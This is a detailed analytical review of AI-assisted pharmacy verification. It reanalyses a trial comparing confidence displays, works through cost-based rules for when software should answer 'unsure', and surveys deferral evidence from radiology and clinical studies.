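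A study would need roughly 560 false approvals per display to have the usual 80% chance of finding a significant difference if the true rates were 76.7% and 83.3%. With two false approvals per pharmacist, each group would need about 280 pharmacists.

### More caution or better judgement

Combining the cases shows whether the histogram helped pharmacists distinguish misfills from correct fills or just made them readier to reject. The next table gives sensitivity (d') and criterion (c), which were introduced earlier. A lower c means the pharmacist rejects more readily. These figures are calculated from the published percentages and ignore clustering, the tendency of decisions by the same pharmacist to be alike.

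| | No AI | Match plot alone | Match plot and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfills caught | 81.2% | 90.6% (326 of 360) | 95.0% (342 of 360) |
| Correct fills accepted | 94.6% | 95.4% (1,088 of 1,140) | 92.5% (1,054 of 1,140) |
| Sensitivity, d' | 2.49 | 3.00 | 3.08 |
| Criterion, c | 0.36 | 0.19 | −0.10 |

Pharmacists' sensitivity, their ability to tell misfills from good vials, was higher with AI advice than without it, whichever display they had. Sensitivity hardly differed between the two displays, but pharmacists with the histogram applied a stricter criterion for accepting a vial. They caught 16 more misfills and rejected 34 more good vials than the other group, roughly the effect that telling the other group to be stricter would have had.

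If every decision were independent, the gap in c would be about 3.5 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), and the gap in d' only half its standard error. But pharmacists differ in how strict they are, and each group had only 15. If individual values of c varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap in c would be only about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could produce. A shift towards rejecting describes the results best, but it isn't firmly established.

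The rates at which pharmacists followed the AI's advice support a similar conclusion. Pharmacists who saw the histogram followed the advice 94.6% of the time when it was right and 14.1% when it was wrong. Those who saw only the match plot followed it 97.2% of the time when it was right and 19.3% when it was wrong. With right advice as the signal to detect, d' was 2.69 with the histogram and 2.79 without it, so the histogram group followed the AI less often but was no better at telling good advice from bad.

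When the AI advised "reject", pharmacists with the histogram did better on both kinds of vial, which the pooled results don't show. They rejected 96.1% of the misfills, against 91.8% with the match plot alone, and accepted 86.2% of the good vials, against 81.2%. Extra caution would have made them reject more misfills but accept fewer good vials. For these vials, d' is about 2.85 with the histogram and 2.28 without it.

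A plausible reason is that a histogram in mixed colours made pharmacists look again before following the advice. One pharmacist in the trust study said that red in the chart made them double-check. For this purpose, the histogram may work much as the focus groups hoped. But the comparison is one of several ways to divide the data, and it should be repeated with other pharmacists before anyone relies on it.

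When the AI advised "accept", however, the histogram group rejected two more of the 30 misfills than the other group, but it also rejected 53 of 900 good vials, compared with seven. These extra rejections were the largest difference between the displays in the trial, and almost all of them were mistakes.

### Explaining the extra rejections

Lester and colleagues argue that the histogram reminded pharmacists that the AI could be wrong, and that this doubt made them more cautious. They cite research describing pharmacists as risk-averse and uncomfortable with ambiguity. They accept that the extra rejections create work, but consider it worthwhile to stop misfills. They also mention a study in which pathologists preferred an AI that raised too many alarms to one that missed disease.

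The argument about priorities is reasonable, but the psychological explanation fits the data less well. Lester and colleagues write that pharmacists with the histogram were more likely to reject both correct and incorrect fills, whatever the AI advised. But when the AI wrongly advised "reject", these pharmacists rejected fewer correct fills than the match-plot group did (33 versus 45).

Extra rejections also occurred among correctly filled vials that the AI approved, even though their histograms were all solid green and gave no reason for doubt. One participant in the trust study said that an all-green chart made the decision easier. If the histogram caused the 53 rejections of these vials, pharmacists must have carried over their caution from other vials whose charts had mixed colours.

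One or two pharmacists may also account for most of the rejections. The 53 rejections average about 3.5 for each of the 15 pharmacists, but 40 of them could have come from a single pharmacist who misread the display and rejected good vials. Results for each pharmacist would show whether this happened. Lester and colleagues point readers to the code for training the model, but they don't mention the pharmacists' individual decisions in their data statement.

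Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2024) explained the same percentages differently in the July 2024 manuscript of *Effect of uncertainty-aware artificial intelligence models on human reaction time and decision-making*. They wrote that the histogram advice "may be confusing or misleading to pharmacists" and recommended looking for other ways to present it or giving users more training. In the published version, they attributed the percentages to caution instead. Confusion would probably have slowed people down, and they did not slow down. But the trial was not set up to distinguish confusion from caution, so a designer should treat both explanations as suggestions.

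In a pharmacy, the histogram could lead pharmacists to send back many more good vials. Lester and colleagues report that the average US community pharmacy filled 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022. Suppose that 2% of these (an invented figure) are misfilled when they reach the pharmacist, and that the AI is as accurate as it was before the researchers added errors. If pharmacists behaved as they did in the trial, they would catch about one more misfill a week with the histogram than with the match plot alone, but they would also send back about 60 more good vials. Some pharmacies might accept that tradeoff for high-risk drugs, but probably not for every prescription.

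### Faster answers and longer looks

Pharmacists with the histogram answered faster in all four cases.

| Fill and AI advice | Match plot alone | Match plot and histogram | Difference | Histogram compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misfill, "reject" | 6.33 s | 5.41 s | 0.92 s | Faster |
| Misfill, "accept" (false approval) | 7.72 s | 5.80 s | 1.92 s | Faster |
| Correct fill, "accept" | 5.08 s | 4.82 s | 0.26 s | Faster |
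| Correct fill, "reject" (false rejection) | 9.28 s | 7.61 s | 1.67 s | Slower |

Lester and colleagues do not say which case each pair of times belongs to. The table is based on the assumption that the times follow the order of the rows in the paper's accuracy chart, which makes correct approvals the quickest decisions, as one would expect. If the times follow the order in which the text discusses the cases, the second and third rows should be swapped. The unaided times appear only in a chart, but Lester and colleagues state that pharmacists were no faster with the match plot alone than without AI in any of the four cases.

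The histogram group answered more quickly even though their screen showed more and, as Tsai and colleagues found, they looked at the photograph of the fill for slightly longer. Median viewing times for the images and AI displays add up to roughly two seconds, while responses took about five to nine. The rest of the time went on things the eye-tracking figures don't separate, such as reading the prescription details, thinking and moving the mouse. A pharmacist could look at the pills for an extra 0.12 seconds and save more than that on other steps, perhaps because a green bar helped them decide sooner.

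The methods also differed. Tsai and colleagues removed extreme viewing times before their analysis and compared medians. If the response times are ordinary averages, a few long pauses could distort them. Each group made only 30 decisions on false approvals, so a single one-minute pause would then add two seconds to the group's average, as much as the whole difference in that row.

Even if the effect is real, it saves little time. The difference is 0.26 seconds on correct fills that the AI approves, which would be nearly all of a pharmacy's vials. Over 1,215 prescriptions, that comes to about five minutes, far less than it would take to refill 60 good vials.

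### Differences between the groups and the vials

Different pharmacists used each display, although both groups checked the same vials. The match-plot group was about seven years older on average, and five of its 15 members had worked for at least 21 years, compared with one in the histogram group. It had nine community pharmacists and one hospital pharmacist, while the histogram group had six community and five hospital pharmacists. None of these differences was statistically significant, but in groups this small, an imbalance that matters can easily fail to reach significance. Older people tend to respond more slowly, which could explain some of the difference in times. It is harder to guess how age or workplace would affect pharmacists' readiness to reject.

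The trial collected the data needed to check this, because every pharmacist also worked without AI. If the histogram group was already quicker and stricter in the unaided block, the display didn't cause the difference. But the published results combine all 30 pharmacists' unaided decisions into one figure. Lester and colleagues' statistical model allows each pharmacist a different baseline, which partly corrects for such differences, but the published percentages match plain counts, so they don't include that correction. Reporting each group's unaided accuracy and speed separately would improve the evidence without requiring new participants.

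The comparison between AI and no AI has the opposite weakness, because it uses the same people but different vials. Lester and colleagues used separate sets so that pharmacists would not remember a vial from the first block, but they acknowledge that the sets may have differed in ways they didn't anticipate. The misfills shown without AI may have been harder or easier to spot than those in the AI block, where most misfills involved prescribed products from a list of 40 that the model had got wrong. So the rise in misfills caught, from 81.2% to more than 90%, can't be credited entirely to the AI. The researchers could have avoided this by giving half the pharmacists the first set with AI and the second without, and reversing the sets for the other half.

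The order of vials within each block was also the same for everyone, so all 30 pharmacists saw the two false approvals at the same points in the AI block, whether they did that block first or second. Pharmacists who see a false approval near the start of the block haven't yet formed an opinion of the AI, but near the end they may have had a long run of good advice or just received feedback about another mistake. The trial can't separate the effect of the display from the effect of these positions.

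### Related experiments

The Michigan group's next experiment, a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, corrected some of these faults, but it was about timing. Each of the 50 pharmacists tried every kind of assistance. The software drew each pharmacist's vials at random from 300 photographs of 154 products, so the results depend less on particular images or a fixed order. But both kinds of AI assistance used the match plot without the histogram, and the main outcome was trust, so the study doesn't replicate the 2023 comparison.

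Lester and colleagues compare their results with a 2023 experiment by Wysocki and colleagues that came closer to varying only the display. In that experiment, other health professionals used AI with or without an explanation of its output. Decisions were significantly faster with the explanation when the professional and the AI agreed, but there was no significant difference when they disagreed. The pharmacists' results match this only in part, because the histogram group was also faster when the advice was wrong. An explanation also differs from a confidence estimate because it can give reasons for an answer without indicating how likely the answer is to be right.

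Kim and colleagues describe a similar comparison in the diagnosis of balance disorders. Health professionals saw either examination results alone or the results with an explanation. The explanation increased their trust, and those who saw little explanation questioned the system's reliability. As with the pharmacists' trust ratings, these findings don't show whether the health professionals' diagnoses improved.

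Lester and colleagues cite one study in which pathologists using explainable AI needed 35% of the time they took by hand, and another in which they took significantly longer with it than when working alone. Both studies compare having an AI tool with having none, so they can't show what the explanation contributed. Checking a tissue slide also takes much longer than checking a vial, so there is more time to save.

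Lester and colleagues see their trial as evidence against Buçinca and colleagues' finding that explanations may make people rely on AI too much, because pharmacists with the histogram more often rejected correct fills that the AI had approved. But rejecting those fills is underreliance, and it doesn't show that pharmacists would resist the advice if it were wrong. The only direct evidence on whether the histogram helps them resist a false approval is the 25 misfills caught against 23.

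## Deciding when the AI should answer "unsure"

Software that can only answer "accept" or "reject" has to choose one even when it can barely distinguish two look-alike tablets. If it can also answer "unsure", it can give no advice and leave the pharmacist to judge the vial, which researchers call deferral. Zheng and colleagues' last prototype had an "unsure" label, but the Michigan experiments that followed always gave advice. The evidence on deferral therefore comes from other tasks, mainly reading X-rays and mammograms.

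### Two cut-offs from three costs

The standard method for choosing between an answer and no answer goes back to work by C. K. Chow in 1957, according to *Classification with Reject Option* (2025). Chow's rule is to pick whichever option has the lowest expected cost. (This literature calls giving no answer "rejecting", which here would be confusing.)

Let p be the probability that the vial is correctly filled. Suppose that letting a misfill through costs 1,000 units, refilling a good vial costs 5, and an extra check costs 2. The figures are invented, and only their ratios matter. The expected costs are:

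- Accept: (1 − p) × 1,000
- Reject: p × 5
- Unsure: 2

Accepting has a lower expected loss than an extra check when (1 − p) × 1,000 is less than 2, or p is above 0.998. Rejecting has a lower expected loss than an extra check when 5p is less than 2, or p is below 0.4. The software should answer "unsure" when p is between 0.4 and 0.998.

| p | Cost of "accept" | Cost of "reject" | Cost of "unsure" | Best answer |
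|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9995 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 2 | Accept |
| 0.99 | 10.00 | 4.95 | 2 | Unsure |
| 0.60 | 400.00 | 3.00 | 2 | Unsure |
| 0.20 | 800.00 | 1.00 | 2 | Reject |

If the software could only accept or reject, the threshold between them would be 0.995, where either answer costs about 4.98. An extra check that costs more than that is never worthwhile. The threshold for accepting rather than answering "unsure" also depends on the drug. The software should accept only above 0.9998 if a misfill costs 10,000, and above 0.98 if it costs 100.

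*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a symmetrical version of the rule, in which both kinds of mistake have the same cost. With an abstention cost of 0.2, the model answers when one class has a probability above 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Developers of a dispensing check likewise need to know whether a vial's probability is above or below each threshold, so the accuracy of the estimates matters much more near 0.4 and 0.998 than elsewhere.

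The p in these formulas must account for how rare misfills are. The confidence that the Michigan software displays ignores this, so developers can't compare it directly with the 0.998 cut-off for "accept". Suppose the prescription is for glipizide, and the model gives glipizide a probability of 0.90 and trazodone 0.10, odds of 9 to 1. If 98% of vials are correctly filled and every misfill would be trazodone, the odds before anyone looks at the photograph are 49 to 1. Assuming the model itself treats the two drugs as equally common, multiplying the two odds gives 441 to 1, so p is 0.9977, just below the cut-off.

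### Errors in the probability and in the extra check

A small error in p near the upper line can do far more harm than a much larger one near the lower line. Suppose the software gives p as 0.999 for 1,000 vials, but only 99% of them are correctly filled. It accepts them all and passes ten misfills instead of the expected one. The misfills cost 10,000 units, whereas extra checks would have cost 2,000. Near the lower line, if the software gives p as 0.35 when the true figure is 0.45, rejecting a vial costs an average of 2.25 units, compared with 2 for an extra check.

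Underconfidence, by contrast, leads to unnecessary checks. A vial with a true p of 0.9995 but a stated p of 0.99 gets an extra check it didn't need, which wastes 1.5 units. That is trivial for one vial, but it adds up if it affects most of a pharmacy's output. Confirming that the upper line is in the right place also takes a lot of data. Even if a developer examined 1,500 vials that scored just above it and found no misfills, the true misfill rate for such vials could still be as high as 0.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

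Chow's rule as worked above assumes that the extra check always gives the right answer. If it misses a share m of misfills and wrongly rejects a share f of good fills, the cost of "unsure" becomes:

2 + (1 − p) × m × 1,000 + p × f × 5

The last row of the table uses rates close to those of unaided pharmacists in the Michigan trial.

| Extra check | Reject below | Accept above |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0.400 | 0.9980 |
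| Misses 2% of misfills, rejects 5% of good fills | 0.889 | 0.9977 |
| Misses 20% of misfills, rejects 5% of good fills | 0.987 | 0.9972 |

If the check is as weak as the one in the last row, "unsure" is the best answer only in a narrow range, and the software should reject most doubtful vials. So "unsure" should trigger a better check than the usual glance at the screen. For example, the pharmacist could tip the tablets onto a tray and turn them over, or ask a colleague to look.

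The calculation also treats the software's advice as the final decision, although a pharmacist looks at every vial. If she caught half of the false approvals, the average penalty for a wrong "accept" would be 500 and the upper line would fall to 0.996. Lowering the line for this reason relies on the pharmacist staying alert when the software is nearly always right.

Unfamiliar pills need a separate rule. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where the known classes are hard to tell apart, from novelty, where the input is unlike the training data. Chow's rule handles only ambiguity, since an unfamiliar pill can still get a high p. The software should also answer "unsure" when a novelty test, such as the distance measure described earlier, indicates that the input is unlike the training data.

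### Coverage and the errors that remain

Coverage is the share of vials for which the software gives an answer, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the confidence needed for an answer usually lowers both. The next table applies different confidence cut-offs to the 1,000 invented photographs from the calibration example, in which the model named 52 products wrongly.

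| Answer only if confidence is at least | Answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 1,000 | 100% | 52 | 5.2% |
| 0.6 | 980 | 98% | 40 | 4.1% |
| 0.8 | 950 | 95% | 28 | 2.9% |
| 0.9 | 900 | 90% | 18 | 2.0% |

At a cut-off of 0.9, the software withholds 100 answers, of which 34 were wrong and 66 right. Withholding the first 20 removes 12 errors, but withholding the last 50 removes only 10. The remaining 18 errors all have high confidence, and no cut-off can remove them without withholding many more correct answers.

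A real model can show a sharper contrast in accuracy between the cases it answers and those it defers. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used a model that looked for animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The model deferred about 1% of images, and it was right for 97.8% of those it answered but would have been right for only 57.7% of those it deferred. For comparison, a cut-off of 0.8 on Lester and colleagues' earlier pill model would defer 2.2% of vials, or about 27 a week at an average US pharmacy.

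Like overall accuracy, selective error has the weakness of counting false approvals and false rejections equally. A cut-off can also work badly if it is based on the wrong quantity. If the software in the Michigan trial had answered "unsure" whenever the histogram had mixed colours, it would have withheld 16 of its 22 correct warnings and still made both false approvals.

A cut-off on p would keep the warnings where the model gave the prescribed product very little probability. It would not stop a confident false approval, because that also has a high p. Evaluators should therefore report coverage together with the number of misfills among the vials the software accepts.

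### Taking account of what the pharmacist does well

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every extra check, as if the pharmacist were equally good with all vials. Suppose the AI is right for 80% of photographs with an odd background and 80% of photographs of two strengths that differ by one character. If the pharmacist is right for 97% of the first group and 75% of the second, deferring to the pharmacist improves accuracy on the first group but reduces it on the second. Learned deferral trains the software to account for this difference.

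*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes early methods that estimated how likely the model and the expert were to be right, then deferred to the expert when the expert's chance was higher. Later methods trained the model and the deferral rule together, so that the model concentrated on cases the expert found hard. Both approaches need many examples of the expert's own decisions, which are expensive to collect, and many methods assume that the expert who supplied the examples will also use the finished system. The 2025 method tries to address these problems by inferring a new expert's strengths from a small set of their answers.

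The same expert's accuracy can also change during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes software that tracks an expert's recent right and wrong answers and adjusts how often it defers to them. It did consistently better than standard learned deferral on image classification, chest X-rays and hate speech. The idea is attractive for a pharmacist at the end of a twelve-hour day, but the method learns from whether the expert was right. Pharmacies rarely find that out, because an unnoticed misfill looks the same in the records as a correct approval.

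Combining a pharmacist's judgment with an AI's can help more when the two make different mistakes. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scarring, found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at early disease. Combining them reduced the number of scans that radiologists had to assess by 73.7% to 92.0%. Pharmacists and pill-recognition software probably complement each other less, because look-alike tablets confuse both. A pharmacy would do well to start with fixed cut-offs for answering "unsure" and collect decisions that pharmacists make without the AI before considering a more elaborate method.

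### Deferral in simulations and in a screening programme

Most clinical studies of deferral are simulations. Researchers take decisions that doctors made without AI and the model's predictions for the same cases, then calculate what would have happened if the model had answered some cases and the doctors the rest.

Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, applied a model that deferred when uncertain to 414 chest X-rays from 115 patients. Nine physicians had judged whether the images showed signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. The model deferred when its probability was between 0.357 and 0.643, as it did for 20.8% of images.

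| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 80.8% |
| AI alone | 84.7% |
| AI answers, physicians take the deferred images | 86.9% |
| Physicians on the deferred images | 69.8% |
| AI on the deferred images | 59.6% |

Deferral raised accuracy because the physicians were about ten points more accurate than the model on the images it deferred to them. However, they were 11 points less accurate on those images than they were overall. The gain over AI alone was modest, and the confidence intervals overlap.

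Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a system closer to one that answers "accept", "reject" or "unsure" for a vial. Their software used a lower cut-off to identify confidently normal mammograms and an upper one to identify confidently suspicious ones, and left the rest to a radiologist. They tested it on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. Working alone, the software found fewer cancers than the average radiologist and raised more false alarms. When it left uncertain cases to the radiologist, the two together found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologist alone and correctly cleared 1.0 percentage point more of the normal examinations. The software could classify 63% of examinations as normal without a radiologist.

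Vara, which develops the software, funded this study. Leibig and colleagues acknowledge its main assumption, that radiologists accept every confident answer and judge the remaining cases just as they had without AI.

A later version has been used in Germany's breast screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used the software. It tagged 59.4% of these women's examinations as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, leaving about 39% unclassified. Radiologists still read every image, and the software alerted them if they called an examination normal that it had tagged highly suspicious.

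After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds for unclassified ones and 99 seconds for those with an alert. A designer would want people to divide their time this way, though the unclassified images were probably harder anyway. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, so the groups may differ in ways that the adjustment missed. The study also compared the whole system with no AI, so it can't show how much leaving some examinations unclassified contributed to the results.

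### What clinicians do when the AI defers

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption behind the simulations. They asked 259 clinicians in nine US states how they would treat patients with acute respiratory failure, using cases based on real hospital patients. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. The clinicians worked through three cases alone and then six with AI. The AI showed all its predictions to roughly half of the clinicians. For the others, it replaced the wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you".

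The table gives results for the predictions that the software either withheld or would have withheld.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral removed the unneeded treatments that wrong predictions had caused, but clinicians still left out needed treatment about as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. The rise in omitted treatment from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, while the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The software in this experiment was better at deferring than any real system could be, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction. They also withheld a few right ones to make the deferral less perfect.

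Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took "defers" to mean that the AI had found nothing, even though everyone had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the conditions for which the AI gave a prediction may have come to mind more easily. Clinicians who had never used decision support in practice accounted for most of the effect. Their rate of missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points, compared with two points among the others. However, this comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. Tiredness may also have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first.

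In a pharmacy, the equivalent of a missed treatment is a missed misfill. A pharmacist who sees no red cross may assume that the software found nothing wrong. The risk is greater if the software defers on only one feature. A screen with green ticks for colour and shape and a blank for the imprint would resemble the one in this experiment, where the AI answered some questions and left others open. The message should state the remaining check, for example "Imprint not checked: read it on the tablet", and the box should not look like a pass.

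### Hiding the tentative answer

Software that defers still has a most likely answer, and a designer has to decide whether to show it. Bondi and colleagues tested this choice by showing 198 members of the public 80 images that an AI model had deferred and asking whether each contained an animal. Each image came with no message, a note that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both the note and the prediction.

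People were right for 61.9% of images when they saw only the deferral note and 58.4% when they saw no message. Bondi and colleagues think the note made people concentrate harder because they expected a difficult image. Showing the model's prediction reduced average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other three conditions.

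The result favours hiding the answer, but the researchers chose the 80 images so that the model was right on exactly half, which is no better than guessing in a yes-or-no task. A tentative answer that is right 80% of the time might help more than it hurts. The participants and the model also tended to fail on the same images, so people were most open to influence when the model was wrong. Two experts on the Serengeti images did better with the deferral note too, but their other results differed a little from the public's, and Bondi and colleagues don't expect the pattern to hold for every task.

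*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) takes the opposite approach, which it calls guided deferral: a language model passes difficult cases to a clinician together with guidance on the decision. The evidence for this approach comes from a pilot study, so Bondi and colleagues' larger experiment should carry more weight for now.

A reasonable compromise for pills is for the software to hide whether it leans towards "accept" or "reject" but still tell the pharmacist what to look for, as in "Check imprint: N3 or N4?" This gives her the useful part of the model's output without a verdict to agree with. Nobody appears to have tested this approach with pharmacists.

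### Trust in the advice that remains

One objection to deferral is that a pharmacist who sees the software answer "unsure" on hard vials may conclude that it must be right whenever it accepts or rejects one. She would then be less likely to catch a wrong vial that the software approved with high confidence, which is the one error that deferral can't remove.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, looked for such an effect in a preregistered experiment with 455 people. Participants made eight financial decisions, choosing before they saw the AI's advice each time. For one group, the AI gave no advice on two randomly chosen decisions from the middle four. The main measure was how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions.

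The 30% who rated their own financial skill most highly followed the AI's advice in 53.3% of decisions after abstentions, compared with 38.2% when it had always advised. Everyone else followed it in 68.1% of decisions after abstentions and 73.4% without them, a difference that could be chance. The self-rated experts didn't become significantly more confident in the AI's recommendations, which counts against the idea that scarcity made the advice seem more credible. They did report less mental effort. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that abstentions kept them from tiring of advice, but in their analysis, this accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of extra acceptance.

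The experiment can't settle the objection, because the AI's advice was always right. Greater acceptance was harmless there, but in a pharmacy, pharmacists could become more likely to accept the AI's false approvals as well as its correct warnings. They would probably resemble the participants who rated themselves as experts, the group in which acceptance rose.

The German screening data weakly suggest that a reassuring answer can reduce scrutiny. Radiologists found cancer in 20 of the 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000), and in 25 of 107,164 in the control group (2.3 per 10,000), where they couldn't see the tags. But these are raw counts of rare events, and the AI group's normal examinations may have been easier. Eisemann and colleagues report that this group contained a larger share of examinations tagged normal because of how radiologists chose to use the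 software.

Suppose an AI without an "unsure" option approves ten misfills and pharmacists catch 60% of them, so four reach patients. If the AI instead answers "unsure" for six of the ten, and pharmacists catch 80% of those and still catch 60% of the other four, an average of 2.8 reach patients. The benefit would disappear if pharmacists caught only 30% of the four misfills the AI still approved, rather than 60%.

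The margin shrinks if pharmacists respond to "unsure" as the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study did. If they caught only 70% of the six deferred misfills, a fall in their catch rate to 45% on the other four would eliminate the gain.

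## Giving the pharmacist an "unsure" response

Zheng and colleagues use "unsure" in two senses. In their last prototype, it is a yellow status that appears when the model's predictions fall below a threshold. In their discussion of the design, it is a choice for the user, alongside accept and reject. The pharmacist still decides whether a vial with the yellow status goes out, but a vial that the pharmacist marks "unsure" has to wait until someone makes that decision. The pharmacists in the focus groups valued the three options but never checked vials with them.

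The experiments that followed gave pharmacists only two options. In the trial published in 2025, pharmacists had to click "accept" or "reject" for every vial, as Kim and colleagues describe in the trust study. In the 2026 experiment on timing, Kim and colleagues let pharmacists who disagreed with the AI confirm or change their answer, but not withhold it. No published experiment with pharmacists appears to include a third response, so its effect on dispensing decisions is untested.

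Having only two buttons also makes the existing results harder to interpret. A pharmacist in doubt had to pick one, and "reject" was the safer choice because nobody had to refill a simulated vial. Lester and colleagues write that the histogram could lead to "unnecessary double-checks", although pressing "reject" meant that the fill was wrong. The histogram group rejected 53 good vials against the AI's advice, and some of those rejections may have been requests for a closer look. An "unsure" button would have let the researchers count those requests separately.

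### Nine combinations of answers

The software and the pharmacist can each respond with accept, reject or unsure, which makes nine cases. The table lists a proposed next step for each, on the assumption that the pharmacist has the final say.

| | Pharmacist accepts | Pharmacist rejects | Pharmacist is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI accepts** | Release the vial | Refill it and inspect the stock bottle or robot cassette it came from | Hold it, open the container and read the imprint |
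| **AI rejects** | Recheck the feature that the AI marked, and release the vial if it matches | Refill it and inspect the source | Hold it, open the container, and refill unless the imprint clearly matches |
| **AI is unsure** | Release it only after reading the imprint | Refill it and inspect the source | Hold it, open the container, then ask a second checker if doubt remains |

A pharmacist's rejection leads to a refill whatever the AI advises, because an unneeded refill is a minor problem compared with a misfill. Inspecting the source matters because other vials may contain the same wrong tablets, as could have happened with the mixed trazodone cassette. An AI rejection alone doesn't lead to a refill, because most AI rejections in a working pharmacy would probably be false alarms.

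When the AI accepts a vial but the pharmacist is unsure, seeing four green ticks may lead her to dismiss her doubt, so she should look at the tablets again rather than the screen.

When the AI is unsure and the pharmacist accepts, her usual glance may not be enough to catch a misfill. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports experiments in which people judged whether two faces matched, with computer labels that were sometimes wrong and sometimes left the pair unresolved. For the unresolved pairs, people correctly judged 74% to 88% of matches but only 40% to 69% of mismatches, which correspond to misfills in a dispensing check. They generally did even worse when the label was wrong, so leaving a pair unresolved was better than mislabelling it.

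### What "unsure" should set in motion

Airport security officers also judge an image within seconds. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that when an officer decides a bag might contain a prohibited item, the bag gets a secondary search, typically a test for traces of explosives and a search by hand. Similarly, radiologists reading mammograms can assign category 0 in BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's reporting system, which means that the assessment is incomplete and needs more images or earlier ones for comparison. Both responses lead to new evidence, which an "unsure" button would not do if it only moved the vial to another list.

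The right examination for a vial depends on the reason for the doubt.

| Reason for doubt | First step | If doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph hides the imprint | Open the container and read both sides of a tablet | Ask a second checker |
| Two strengths differ by one character | Read the imprint under magnification beside the reference | Ask a second checker |
| The tablets don't all look alike | Tip the whole contents onto a tray | Refill the vial and inspect the source |
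| The manufacturer is unfamiliar | Compare the tablets and NDC with the stock bottle and the manufacturer's description | Hold the vial until a pharmacist confirms the product |

A pharmacist checking remotely can't open the container, so she needs a new photograph. It should show the tablets spread on a tray with both faces visible, because another picture from above the vial may not show the imprint either. The focus-group pharmacists wanted to handle the product for this reason. One also suggested weighing the tablets, which could help confirm the drug and the quantity.

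A second checker should look at the tablets before hearing what the first pharmacist thinks or what the AI advised. Zheng and colleagues note that double-checks can introduce new errors, such as miscommunication. They also list coworker availability as a condition that affects verification, and a pharmacist working alone at night may have nobody to ask. She can refill the vial instead, but only from a different, freshly scanned stock bottle, because if the doubt concerns the tablets in the original bottle, refilling from it would put the same tablets in the new vial.

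The software should also record what the pharmacist doubts. *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the “Don’t Know” Response Option*, which concerns tests of knowledge about autism, describes the criticism that "don't know" hides partial knowledge. Someone may be able to rule out several answers without being certain of the right one. Similarly, a pharmacist may be sure of the colour and shape but unable to read the imprint. One tap on "imprint", "mixed tablets" or "unfamiliar product" would preserve this information for the next person who checks. A compulsory typed reason would take longer, and busy staff might type anything to get past it.

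The pharmacist who answers "unsure" should be responsible for the vial until another named pharmacist takes it over. The vial should sit in a separate tray, and the computer should block its sale. The technician who filled it can tip out the tablets or take a new photograph, but shouldn't decide whether the vial is correct, in keeping with Wisconsin's rule against verifying one's own work. If a central pharmacy checks images for another site, the remote pharmacist should remain responsible for the decision unless a pharmacist at that site accepts it. At the end of a shift, every held vial should be handed over to another named pharmacist.

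### When people can say "don't know"

Research on eyewitnesses suggests that people often overlook an option that nobody mentions, so an "unsure" button may help even though pharmacists can already pause and open a vial. Nathan Weber and Tim Perfect describe two experiments in The Jury Expert, a publication for trial consultants. In one, 420 people watched a film of a crime and later judged whether a single photograph showed the offender. Of those who answered in their own words, 2% said they didn't know, compared with 19% of those who had a "don't know" button.

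The remaining answers were more accurate with the button, and the witnesses made as many correct identifications and correct rejections as without it. In the second experiment, 439 people looked at line-ups of six. The option again improved accuracy without reducing correct identifications of the offender, but it reduced correct rejections of line-ups that contained only innocent people, because some witnesses who would have correctly said that the offender was absent said that they didn't know instead.

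The pharmacy equivalent of that loss is a misfill that the pharmacist marks "unsure" when she would otherwise have rejected it. This does no harm if she then opens the vial and finds the error, but the misfill could reach a patient if the follow-up is careless. The analogy is also limited because witnesses compare a face with a memory, while a pharmacist has both images in front of her.

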